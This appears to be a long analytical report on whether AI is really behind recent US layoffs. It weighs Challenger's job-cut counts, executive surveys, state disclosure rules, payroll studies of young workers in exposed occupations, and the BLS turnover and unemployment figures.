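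The tests on hiring, profits and spending apply to the whole company, so their results overlap. Over-hiring could account for 200 of the cuts and AI spending for 150, but some people are counted in both figures. These tests show that Larkhill had a motive for the cuts, but only the tests on particular roles can show whether AI took over any work.

### When AI takes the money rather than the work

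Andy Challenger's remark that AI is replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it replaces the jobs, describes the budget-shift cut. In this kind of layoff, a company cuts people it would have kept if it hadn't been buying AI, but no software does their work. The cut is therefore neither job replacement nor a false label, though people who argue about AI washing tend to treat it as one or the other.

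Some companies have been open about this. When the software company Atlassian cut 1,600 roles in March, it said the savings would fund more spending on AI, according to The Irish Times. Autodesk, which makes design software, said it was redirecting investment towards AI when it cut 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales, in January. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Meta have also said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash.

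Oracle's 21,000 cuts this year also followed increased investment in AI, according to The Irish Times. NerdWallet's list of April announcements gives a much higher figure of 30,000. A former Oracle strategist told The Irish Times that managers had pressed staff to use AI and that the company was using employees to train their eventual replacement. If she is right, Oracle was both paying for AI and hoping it would take over her work.

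Layoffs can help offset the effect of data-centre spending on a company's profits, even if they save far less than the data centres cost. Meta's April layoffs might save $4 billion a year, against at least $125 billion of capital spending. But companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, rather than deducting it all from profits in the year they buy it. If all $125 billion went on equipment that lasts five years, it would reduce profits by $25 billion a year, and the layoffs would offset 16% of that.

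This fits the explanation in Eudia's repost from Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson. He said large technology companies were cutting jobs partly to hold their profit margins steady while they spent tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. He expected AI to reduce their need for labour eventually, but thought it had not yet done so significantly.

Particle News summarised a Goldman Sachs analysis in which companies that announced layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower growth in profits. One would expect faster capital spending with budget-shift cuts. Slower profit growth would also fit relabelled layoffs, but because interest costs reduce profits, it is hard to tell the two kinds of layoff apart from outside.

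AI can also lead to layoffs by hurting an employer's business. The Irish Times noted that many of the layoffs were at software companies whose shares had fallen sharply in an AI-driven sell-off, and which now wanted to move towards the technology. Suppose Larkhill's hotel customers cancel their subscriptions and use a general AI agent to manage bookings instead. Larkhill then lays people off because it has lost customers it would have kept without AI. None of the five meanings of "AI layoff" quite covers this case. It would be wrong to call it AI washing or to conclude that Larkhill had automated its own work.

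### Reasons to exaggerate AI's role, and to hide it

People who accuse companies of relabelling layoffs assume that investors like to hear about AI, and sometimes investors do. CBS News reported that shares in Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced plans to move from footwear to AI, though that was a change of business rather than a layoff. Shares in Block and the network equipment maker Cisco also rose significantly after the companies announced new strategies and job cuts, according to The Irish Times.

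Analyses of many announcements together find no such reward:

| Analysis | Companies or announcements | What happened to share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, in The Irish Times | AI-related job cuts in the year to August 2026 | Fewer than half rose the next day; on average they did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index over 30 trading days |
| CNBC, in TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026) | 23 large US companies | 56% fell, by an average of 25% |
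| Goldman Sachs, in Particle News | Public companies whose layoffs cited automation or restructuring | Fell by about 2% on average |

In the CNBC count, share prices fell at 13 of the 23 companies, which is close to what chance would produce. The average fall of 25% is far too large to be mainly a reaction to layoffs. Many of the companies that cite AI make software, and investors were selling software shares for other reasons. The same problem affects the Financial Times comparison, because the Nasdaq includes chipmakers and other companies that gained from AI.

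A fair test would compare similar layoffs that companies explained differently. In the Goldman Sachs analysis, which comes closest to this, shares fell further when companies said "restructuring" than when they cited automation. So blaming AI could help a company even if its shares fell, because they might have fallen further with a different explanation. But companies that cite restructuring may be in worse trouble, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

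Executives may also be acting on an outdated belief about how investors react to layoffs. Cappelli told Lichtenberg about research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to raise their share price and never carried out. Investors eventually noticed, and the price rises stopped. If investors are now learning to distrust AI layoffs too, companies should have less incentive to blame AI for layoffs that had another cause.

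Companies also have reasons to understate AI's role. Employees who think that software will replace them may leave or refuse to help train it, and customers may object. A New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would require employers to give workers 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay or retraining if AI caused their displacement "in whole or in substantial part". The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that wilful violations could cost an employer up to $10,000 a day. Such a law would discourage companies from blaming AI for ordinary layoffs, and would give those that had replaced people with AI a reason to cite another cause.

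AI's role is easiest to hide when a company leaves a job empty, because the company never has to mention AI. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that she didn't find the big layoff announcements very credible, but thought AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring because people could do slightly more with less. If she is right, companies exaggerate AI's part in the layoffs they announce.

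### What executives report in surveys

Executives answering an anonymous survey have less reason to impress investors. In February, the US National Bureau of Economic Research published a study of thousands of executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nearly 90% said AI had had no effect on employment at their companies over the previous three years, according to Rogelberg.

The survey contradicts the Challenger count less than it seems to. If AI had affected employment at only one company in ten, and those included some of the largest, they could easily account for 21,490 planned cuts in a month. The survey also mostly covers a period before employers began to cite AI so often.

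In a February working paper by the same organisation, cited by the Irish Times, executives expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years. Across all 160 million US payroll jobs, that would be about 1.1 million jobs, or 31,000 a month, which is more than employers attributed to AI in April. Companies could achieve most of this reduction without layoffs, but the forecast gives little support to the view that the April figure must be invented.

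When Goldman Sachs asked its bankers about their clients in 2025, they reported that 11% of clients were cutting staff because of AI. Fortune (2025) put the figure at 31% for technology, media and communications companies. Almost half of the bankers said their clients were mainly using AI to raise productivity and revenue, while a fifth said they were mainly using it to cut costs. These answers are second-hand, and bankers probably hear the explanations that companies prepare for investors. *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that Goldman Sachs' economists found AI's role in layoffs to be modest and unproven across the wider economy.

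Davenport and Srinivasan's survey found that AI's potential led to far more job cuts than AI already in use, which helps explain why these results differ. An executive who laid people off in the hope that a chatbot will work can truthfully tell one researcher that AI led to job cuts and another that AI has not yet replaced anyone. Questions about whether AI "affected" employment don't separate cuts made in anticipation of AI from replacement by AI already in use.

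### What disclosure rules have found

Governments have begun to formally ask employers whether automation led to layoffs. New York's layoff notice form has a box for automation and asks employers that tick it to name the technology. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the state ticked the box. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported in February that these companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all talked about adopting AI.

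None of the 160 companies ticked the box for AI. If each had a 4.5% chance of citing AI, the same as AI's share of announced job cuts in 2025, about seven would be expected to tick it, and the chance of none doing so would be less than one in a thousand. But the share of companies that cite AI is probably smaller than AI's share of job cuts, because a few large employers account for many AI-attributed cuts. If it were 1%, the chance of no ticks would be one in five. Most of these layoffs also came before the spring surge in AI-attributed cuts, since the figure of 160 had already been reported by February 2026.

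Employers may also be unsure what the box means. The National Law Review points out that New York added the question without amending the law behind it, so employers lack guidance on whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only reason for a layoff or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the question will be only a checkbox until there is clear guidance.

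Newer rules and proposals describe the link between AI and job losses in different ways:

| Rule or bill | Link to AI that employers must report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Automation "contributed" to the layoff | In use since March 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | The reduction is connected to AI or other technological change | In effect since October 2026 |
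| California SB 951 | AI or other automated technology caused the layoff | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Displacement, reduced hours and unfilled posts because of AI | Passed by the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature on 27 August |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs | Still a bill in Congress |

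These differences could change the results considerably. Larkhill's 20 budget-shift cuts are arguably connected to AI, so they might count in Connecticut, but in California the company could argue that its budget caused them. Littler notes that California didn't change its coverage thresholds, so layoffs that were too small to require notice still won't require it. California will publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement, but Giella reports that the law doesn't take effect until July 2027.

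New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover more of what layoff notices miss. Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report every year on their use of AI, including the jobs they left empty because of AI and the new jobs it created, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The reports would include the reduced hiring that Simon described, although employers would still decide which changes AI had caused.

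Under the federal bill, large companies and federal agencies would have to report layoffs related to AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) presents the bill as a way to learn which jobs are disappearing and which workers are retraining. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 5 November 2025, and U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) records that it went to the Senate committee responsible for labour. House members introduced their own version in June 2026. By early December, neither had become law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

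### What happened after the cuts

In Gartner's survey of large companies, about 80% of those that had tried AI or other autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. Angelo reported that companies with high returns had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with low returns or worse results than before.

If AI were mainly replacing people, the companies where it worked best would probably have cut the most. Gartner's result therefore counts against widespread job replacement. It can't show which other explanation is right, because budget-shift, anticipatory and relabelled layoffs could all be equally common at companies with good and bad returns. Successful companies may also have used their gains to grow. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner researcher, said the highest returns went to companies that used AI to make their workers more productive.

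Poitevin also described the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". The 80% would include even a company that cut five jobs out of 10,000, so it doesn't show that the cuts were large. The exact figures deserve some caution because Gartner sells advice on how to use technology and executives judged their own returns.

In a study of US public companies, Ma found no measurable link between productivity and managers' optimism about AI, but did find one between higher productivity and layoffs tied to AI announcements. As with Block, though, dismissing surplus staff could explain the gain without AI.

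Regret is better evidence of motive. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's finding that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. An employer that only used AI as an excuse would have no reason to be disappointed in the software, so the regret suggests that many of these employers believed their own explanation and were wrong. That would make their layoffs anticipatory cuts. Because Forrester expects some of the lost jobs to return abroad or at lower pay, a reader should also check who fills them. If Larkhill refilled its support jobs in Manila, it would be admitting that it still needed people, but it would also be saving money.

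Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known reversal. It said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it largely stopped hiring. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Since Klarna had shrunk mainly by not replacing people who left, it was reversing a hiring policy more than a layoff. It also kept using the AI assistant for part of the work.

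In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 workers they could keep their jobs. The layoff would have passed the first two tests, because the bot was already in use and did the same kind of work as the people it was supposed to replace, but the bank had misjudged how much work was left.

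## Finding out who was cut: junior and repetitive roles in software and finance

The 45 jobs that Commonwealth Bank tried to cut were in customer service, where much of the work is repetitive and many people start their careers. In May 2026 some commentators expected AI to take jobs like these first. Employers rarely publish the ages or ranks of the people they lay off, so testing that prediction requires payroll data as well as layoff announcements.

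### The reporting in May

Umesh Ramakrishnan, a co-founder of the executive search firm Kingsley Gate, told Eadicicco how he expected AI to spread through companies: "It starts at the bottom, and it keeps going up." He said he didn't know where it would stop. Ramakrishnan recruits executives, and the article has no figures on junior staff to support his prediction.

Just before the quotation, Eadicicco mentions Anthropic's 5 May announcement of AI agents for financial work such as building pitchbooks and writing credit memos. A pitchbook is the presentation an investment bank uses to win a client, and a credit memo assesses whether a bank should make a loan. Junior analysts usually draft both, and senior colleagues correct the drafts.

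The launch shows that AI companies want to automate analysts' work, but the software was announced in May, so it can hardly explain the April count. A bank that dismissed analysts in April because of it would have been acting in anticipation. The article doesn't name any bank that had cut analysts.

For software, the article gives more evidence about AI use than about who lost a job. It cites a survey by Google's research arm in which 90% of technology workers used AI, and another by the developer forum Stack Overflow in which 84% used AI tools or planned to. Dan Priest, the chief AI officer of PwC in the US, said he wasn't seeing mass layoffs at most companies and that no whole category of jobs was currently at risk.

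The best-known layoffs of the year did not obviously start with junior employees either. Amazon and Coinbase both said they were removing managers, and Meta's engineering and product teams lost the most people. Block's November cuts fit Ramakrishnan's description better because they affected customer operations and risk operations, which include plenty of routine work, but Block didn't disclose how senior those employees were. The Oliver Wyman survey recorded chief executives' plans to cut junior roles, not cuts they had made.

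### What Challenger's industry figures can show

Challenger breaks its totals down by industry, state and reason, but not by age, seniority or occupation. A programmer at a bank counts under "Financial", and a receptionist at a software company counts under "Technology". If a bank announces 500 cuts, the tables look the same whether it dismisses first-year analysts or managers.

The half-year figures in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) for June show how differently the branches of finance were doing:

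| Industry | Announced cuts, January to June 2025 | Announced cuts, January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 25,798 | 15,469 | −40% |
| FinTech | 1,232 | 7,122 | +478% |
| Insurance | 2,956 | 6,819 | +131% |
| All three | 29,986 | 29,410 | −2% |

Together, the three industries announced about as many cuts as a year earlier, but a journalist could use this table to report that finance cuts had fallen by 40% or that fintech cuts had risen almost sixfold.

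Most of the fintech increase came in May. These companies, which provide financial services mainly through software, announced 5,731 cuts that month, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas said most of those announcements cited AI. Fintech companies had announced only 672 cuts from January to April, so they accounted for at most 672 of the 21,490 cuts that employers attributed to AI in April.

That small number also shows that the industry headings are unreliable. Block, which runs payment services, announced more than 4,000 cuts in February, so Challenger can't have counted them under FinTech and probably put them under Technology. A reader who looked only at the FinTech row for AI's effect on finance would miss them.

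Insurers announced a record 5,711 cuts in November, only slightly above the previous high of 5,459. That was 41% of the 13,921 insurance cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted that year through November. Fintech cuts had reached 15,034 by then, 254% more than a year earlier. Some insurers cited AI, but the count doesn't show whether the people losing their jobs will be claims handlers and clerks or actuaries, programmers and salespeople.

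The fall in the Financial row is weak evidence that banks weren't dismissing large numbers of analysts. The row doesn't measure how many graduates they hired.

### Why junior work might go first

Much of what beginners do is easy to separate from the rest of a job. A senior banker can have AI compare ten companies' profits while keeping the client. Banks already treat this work as a separate assignment because senior bankers have given it to analysts. Software teams likewise give new programmers small bugs to fix and tests to write.

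The results are also easy to check. The banker can compare the figures with the companies' accounts, and a programmer can run a test to see whether it works. It takes longer to find out whether strategic advice was good.

Junior employees are also often interchangeable, like the claims handlers in the earlier example. A bank can divide a departing analyst's work among the other analysts, but it can't easily divide a senior banker's work among colleagues who have never met the clients.

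Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest another reason. AI may be better at replacing codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, learned through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. In their data, entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on it. But they measured codified knowledge partly by how much education a job requires, and the pattern is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation.

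*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes that many entry-level finance roles consist of the kind of information processing that AI speeds up. But a bank could keep its junior team and have it analyse more deals.

### When AI helps beginners most

The main counter-argument is that AI helps inexperienced people most. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* describes a large field study in customer support where an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and lower-skilled workers much more than that of experienced ones. The researchers thought the assistant was partly passing on the best workers' habits to everyone else.

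This could make beginners more attractive to employers. Suppose a novice support agent costs $140 a day and answers 10 questions, while a veteran costs $240 and answers 20. The novice's answers cost $14 each and the veteran's $12, so the employer prefers veterans. If an AI assistant raises the novice's output to 14 questions and leaves the veteran's unchanged, the novice's answers cost $10 each, and the employer has a reason to hire more novices.

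But ten novices can now do the work that used to take fourteen. If the employer doesn't replace any veterans and the number of questions stays the same, it needs fewer novices. So a large productivity gain for novices can increase or reduce how many a company wants.

The argument also works better in customer support than in investment banking. Novices and veterans in support answer the same questions, so a tool that makes novices better lets them compete with veterans. In a bank, analysts prepare the material and senior bankers advise the client. An agent that prepares the material by itself doesn't help analysts compete with senior bankers.

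### Layoffs and posts that nobody fills

A company can employ fewer juniors without dismissing any. Suppose a bank has 100 analysts, each of whom stays for four years, so it hires 25 a year. If it starts to hire 20 a year instead, it will have only 80 analysts after four years. It has made no layoffs, so Challenger has nothing to count, and the graduates it would otherwise have hired may never find out that AI played a part.

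Most of the evidence about young workers describes this second route. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young people left their jobs had fallen since 2022, at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If employers were mainly dismissing young staff because of AI, one would expect the opposite. The difference in young people's employment arose because companies hired fewer of them into exposed occupations.

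Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research on California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Those workers aren't necessarily young, so this doesn't contradict the payroll result.

### The payroll study of young workers

The study uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million people in the US. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They used ratings from the language model GPT-4 of how far such models could help with each task to rank occupations by exposure, then divided the occupations into fifths.

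They then compared people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths with people of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and rose by about 10% in the less exposed group. For every 100 jobs it had in November 2022, the more exposed group had 89 left, but would have had 110 if it had kept pace with the other group. The headline figure of 19% is the difference between 89 and 110 as a share of 110.

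More than half of the 19% gap comes from the 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, and the rest comes from growth that they missed. The gap therefore doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Workers with more experience had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

An early version of the study reported a 13% relative decline, using data up to July 2025, and a later one reported 16%, using data up to September 2025. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms, such as a bad year. The 19% is a simple comparison without that adjustment. Measured the same way, the July 2025 figure was 15%, so the gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months, not six.

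Two findings suggest that AI played a part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do, and found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly had it do tasks for them. They found no such pattern where people mainly used it to support their own work. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But those states may also have more technology companies that were cutting back for other reasons.

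Total employment can look healthy despite a gap this large, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

### Other explanations for the gap

Fortune (2026) reported in June that critics had objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. From 2022, a change in US tax law also stopped companies from immediately deducting research costs, including software development. More remote work might have let employers send junior jobs abroad or made beginners harder to train.

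To test some of these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, then adjusted for each rival cause. They used firms that had been in the data since 2018:

| Adjustment | How far employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations lagged behind |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
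| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost nothing in this test. Construction jobs are very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI, so if rates were the main cause, the occupations least exposed to AI should have suffered most. The gap also kept growing after rates had peaked. But the measure of rate sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

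To test whether the technology boom or the tax change explained the gap, the researchers excluded all computer occupations and, separately, all technology firms. The gap was essentially the same in the first test and only slightly smaller in the second. These exclusions remove most of the jobs that the tax change would have affected. So neither explanation can account for most of the gap, although either could have made software hiring worse.

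Offshoring is harder to test because payroll records don't show it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at occupations that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, because those are also hard to move abroad. Young people in the occupations more exposed to AI still did worse than others, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Researchers still disagree about whether remote work explains some of the decline in young hiring attributed to AI. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reported research in which working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that AI's apparent effect is considerably weaker in some settings after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data and found that AI exposure still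 predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They think the results differ because the other research used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the 8 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes a separate cause. But if AI is best at what universities teach, its effect should appear in graduates' jobs, and adjusting for education removes part of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so education can't be the only cause.

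*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) objects that the relative decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT. Office jobs held up better than others early in the pandemic, so by mid-2020 young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by late 2022, so the end of the pandemic boom doesn't explain the other 17.

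### How far the result applies to software and finance

ADP's sample has too many large firms and too many people in exposed occupations to be typical of American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large official survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance.

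The ADP data and the survey disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. They are much closer for professional, information and financial services combined, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey, although the survey's margin of error runs from 7 to 35. The evidence for a large gap among young office workers in software and finance is therefore stronger than the evidence for a similar gap across the whole economy.

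This result still covers a broad group of industries, including law firms and consultancies as well as banks. It can't show whether the missing people would have built pitchbooks, answered customers or processed payments.

### Employers that adopted AI

Comparing occupations doesn't show whether the companies that stopped hiring juniors were the ones using AI. To investigate this, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work.

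After these firms adopted AI, their junior employment fell sharply relative to firms that hadn't, while senior employment hardly changed. The fall was concentrated in the most exposed occupations and came from slower hiring, not from dismissals or promotions. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) estimates that early-career hiring fell 22% from 2023.

The design controls well for causes that affect all firms equally. If higher interest rates or the tax change had reduced junior hiring everywhere by the same amount, adopters and non-adopters would show no difference. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that hired heavily in 2021 and now wants to save money might both advertise for AI specialists and stop recruiting graduates, even if the AI does none of the graduates' work. The study also counts a firm as an adopter once it looks for people to install AI, which may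 be well before the software is useful.

In the United Kingdom, firms highly exposed to AI have also slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions, according to one study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### France and Canada

American tax law can't explain a fall in junior hiring in other countries, so results from abroad are a useful check. In October 2026 the Banque de France published *Generative AI*, a study of more than 1,500 occupations by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It found that since the end of 2022, employers had reduced permanent hiring of young people more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

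The number of contracts that ended also fell, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Part of the fall in hiring may therefore only reflect people staying in their jobs, though this still leaves fewer vacancies for people looking for a first job.

Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) claims in its headline that remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI. The article reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations and a link between remote work and how easily AI can automate a job. A fall in hiring doesn't mean that anyone was replaced, and the study found that fewer contracts ended. The link also makes the cause harder to identify, because either remote work or AI could explain the fall in hiring for the same jobs.

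A Statistics Canada study published in November, which MoneySense covered in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Jobs with little exposure to AI are the comparison group here, as in the American study, but in Canada youth hiring fell in those jobs too, which suggests a general slowdown.

Mehdi and Frenette (2026) were similarly cautious in an earlier Canadian study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*. They couldn't tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. *AI on the Horizon*, by the research organisation Signal49, reports that almost 90% of Canadian firms that had adopted AI saw no change in employment. But Signal49's own research had also found that employers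 were more likely to reduce junior roles because of AI.

Some of the difference between countries may come from the age groups studied. Some of the Canadian figures that Signal49 cites cover everyone from 15 to 29. In the American data, the gap was 18 points for people aged 22 to 25, but under 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, which could be chance. A study that groups new graduates with students in summer jobs and people who have worked for seven years could easily miss an effect confined to the graduates.

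### Where the next senior staff would come from

Employers have traditionally recovered part of the cost of training beginners from their routine work. Suppose a first-year analyst costs a bank $100,000 a year and does work worth $90,000. Training the analyst costs the bank a net $10,000. If AI can do the same work for $20,000, employing the analyst saves the bank only $20,000, and the net cost of training rises to $80,000.

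A bank might still pay this if it could be sure of keeping the analyst. But trained analysts can leave for a competitor, so each bank has a reason to let other banks train them and to hire them once they have experience. If every bank does this, there will be too few experienced people to hire. The shortage could take a decade to appear, long after the banks see the savings.

Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) reports experts' warnings of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders breaks down. The warning is plausible, but it assumes that beginners need routine work to learn. Building fifty pitchbooks may teach an analyst how to value a company, or it may mostly teach them how to format slides.

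Researchers at the Université de Montréal asked 26 people aged 22 to 35 to log how they used AI at work for a week, then interviewed them. *Does AI help young workers learn—or just work faster?* (LaSalle, 2026) reports that the participants used it to gain knowledge and solve problems as well as to save time, but that the effect depended on where they worked. AI use took up only a small part of most working days. A week's log can't show whether these people will be ready for senior jobs in ten years, and the study includes only people who had been hired.

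Some employers say they want more beginners, including a minority of the chief executives in the Oliver Wyman survey. *Entry-level, overall hiring outlook show improvement in Canada* (Wilson, 2026) reported better prospects for entry-level workers, based on a September survey by the staffing company ManpowerGroup. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites an article titled "IBM will hire your entry-level talent in the age of AI". These are plans too, and IBM, which sells AI, benefits from appearing to create jobs with it.

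Challenger reports that US technology companies announced plans to hire 14,761 people in the first half of 2026, up from 5,510 a year earlier, but its tables don't show how many of those jobs were entry-level.

The payroll data are better evidence because they record people who were actually employed. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 rose in about 30% of the occupations in the most exposed fifth, compared with about 60% of those in the least exposed fifth.

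## Comparing the layoff count with employment data

From January to April 2026, US employers cited AI for 49,135 planned job cuts. For comparison, about seven million people in the United States lose their jobs in four ordinary months.

### The count next to all layoffs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that measures employment, runs the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, known as JOLTS. Every month it asks about 21,000 workplaces how many people they hired, how many left and how many vacancies they had, then scales up the answers to cover all employers outside farming. "Layoffs and discharges" are departures that the employer decided on. The layoff figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for April, and the AI figures from Challenger:

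| Month, 2026 | Layoffs and discharges | AI-attributed cuts | AI-attributed cuts per 100 layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,660,000 | 7,624 | 0.5 |
| February | 1,714,000 | 4,680 | 0.3 |
| March | 1,884,000 | 15,341 | 0.8 |
| April | 1,692,000 | 21,490 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **6,950,000** | **49,135** | **0.7** |

Employers announced about one AI-attributed cut for every 140 people they laid off or dismissed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for May lowered the April layoff figure by 25,000, but this did not change the rounded ratios.

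The Bureau of Labor Statistics described layoffs as "little changed" between March and April, although they fell by 192,000. That drop is about nine times the 21,490 job cuts attributed to AI in April, so even if those cuts had all happened at once, they would not have been distinguishable in the national layoff figures.

AI's share of *announced* cuts over the same four months was 16%. The two percentages differ so much because the cuts Challenger counted, for all reasons combined, equaled only 4% of the layoffs in JOLTS. Saying that AI accounts for 16% of layoffs confuses the two percentages.

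### Why 0.7% is only a rough guide

Challenger counts planned job cuts, while the BLS counts people who have left, so the layoffs Meta announced in April belong in the BLS figures for May. Closing a vacancy does not add to layoffs in JOLTS, and buyouts probably appear there as quits or retirements.

JOLTS also counts many people Challenger would never hear about, such as those fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose season has ended. About half of private-sector layoffs in April were at workplaces with fewer than 50 people. Many of those layoffs would attract no publicity.

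The true share could be higher than 0.7% if AI also led to layoffs that employers didn't announce. If AI had caused 16% of all layoffs, 1.1 million people would have lost their jobs to it in four months. That is very unlikely, because a quarter of April's layoffs were in construction, hotels, restaurants and entertainment, where office software does little of the work. But AI could have caused several times as many layoffs as employers attributed to it without making the national total look unusual.

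A national comparison also makes any effect on one industry look small. In the information industry, which includes software publishers, telecommunications and the media, layoffs rose from 39,000 in April 2025 to 60,000 in April 2026. In finance and insurance, they fell from 61,000 to 31,000. The rise in information layoffs is only coincidentally close to the 21,490 cuts that employers attributed to AI that month. Many of those cuts were in other industries or had not happened yet, and information layoffs had already reached 50,000 in January.

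### How large an effect would show in the unemployment rate

People who doubt that AI is taking jobs often point to the low unemployment rate. Whether this is a good argument depends on how much AI could be expected to raise that rate.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for August reported 7.0 million unemployed people, or 4.1% of the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The labour force is therefore about 171 million people, and unemployment would have to rise by about 171,000 to raise the rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

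Most people who lose a job eventually find another, so the number out of work depends on how many lose their jobs each month and how long they search. If L people lose their jobs to AI every month and each takes M months to find a new one, about L × M of them are unemployed at any time. If AI eliminated jobs at April's rate of 21,490 a month and everyone searched for six months, about 129,000 more people would be unemployed, enough to raise the unemployment rate by 0.08 percentage points.

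| Rise in the unemployment rate | Extra unemployed people | AI job losses a month, if the search takes three months | AI job losses a month, if it takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 171,000 | 57,000 | 29,000 |
| 0.5 points | 855,000 | 285,000 | 143,000 |
| 1 point | 1,710,000 | 570,000 | 285,000 |

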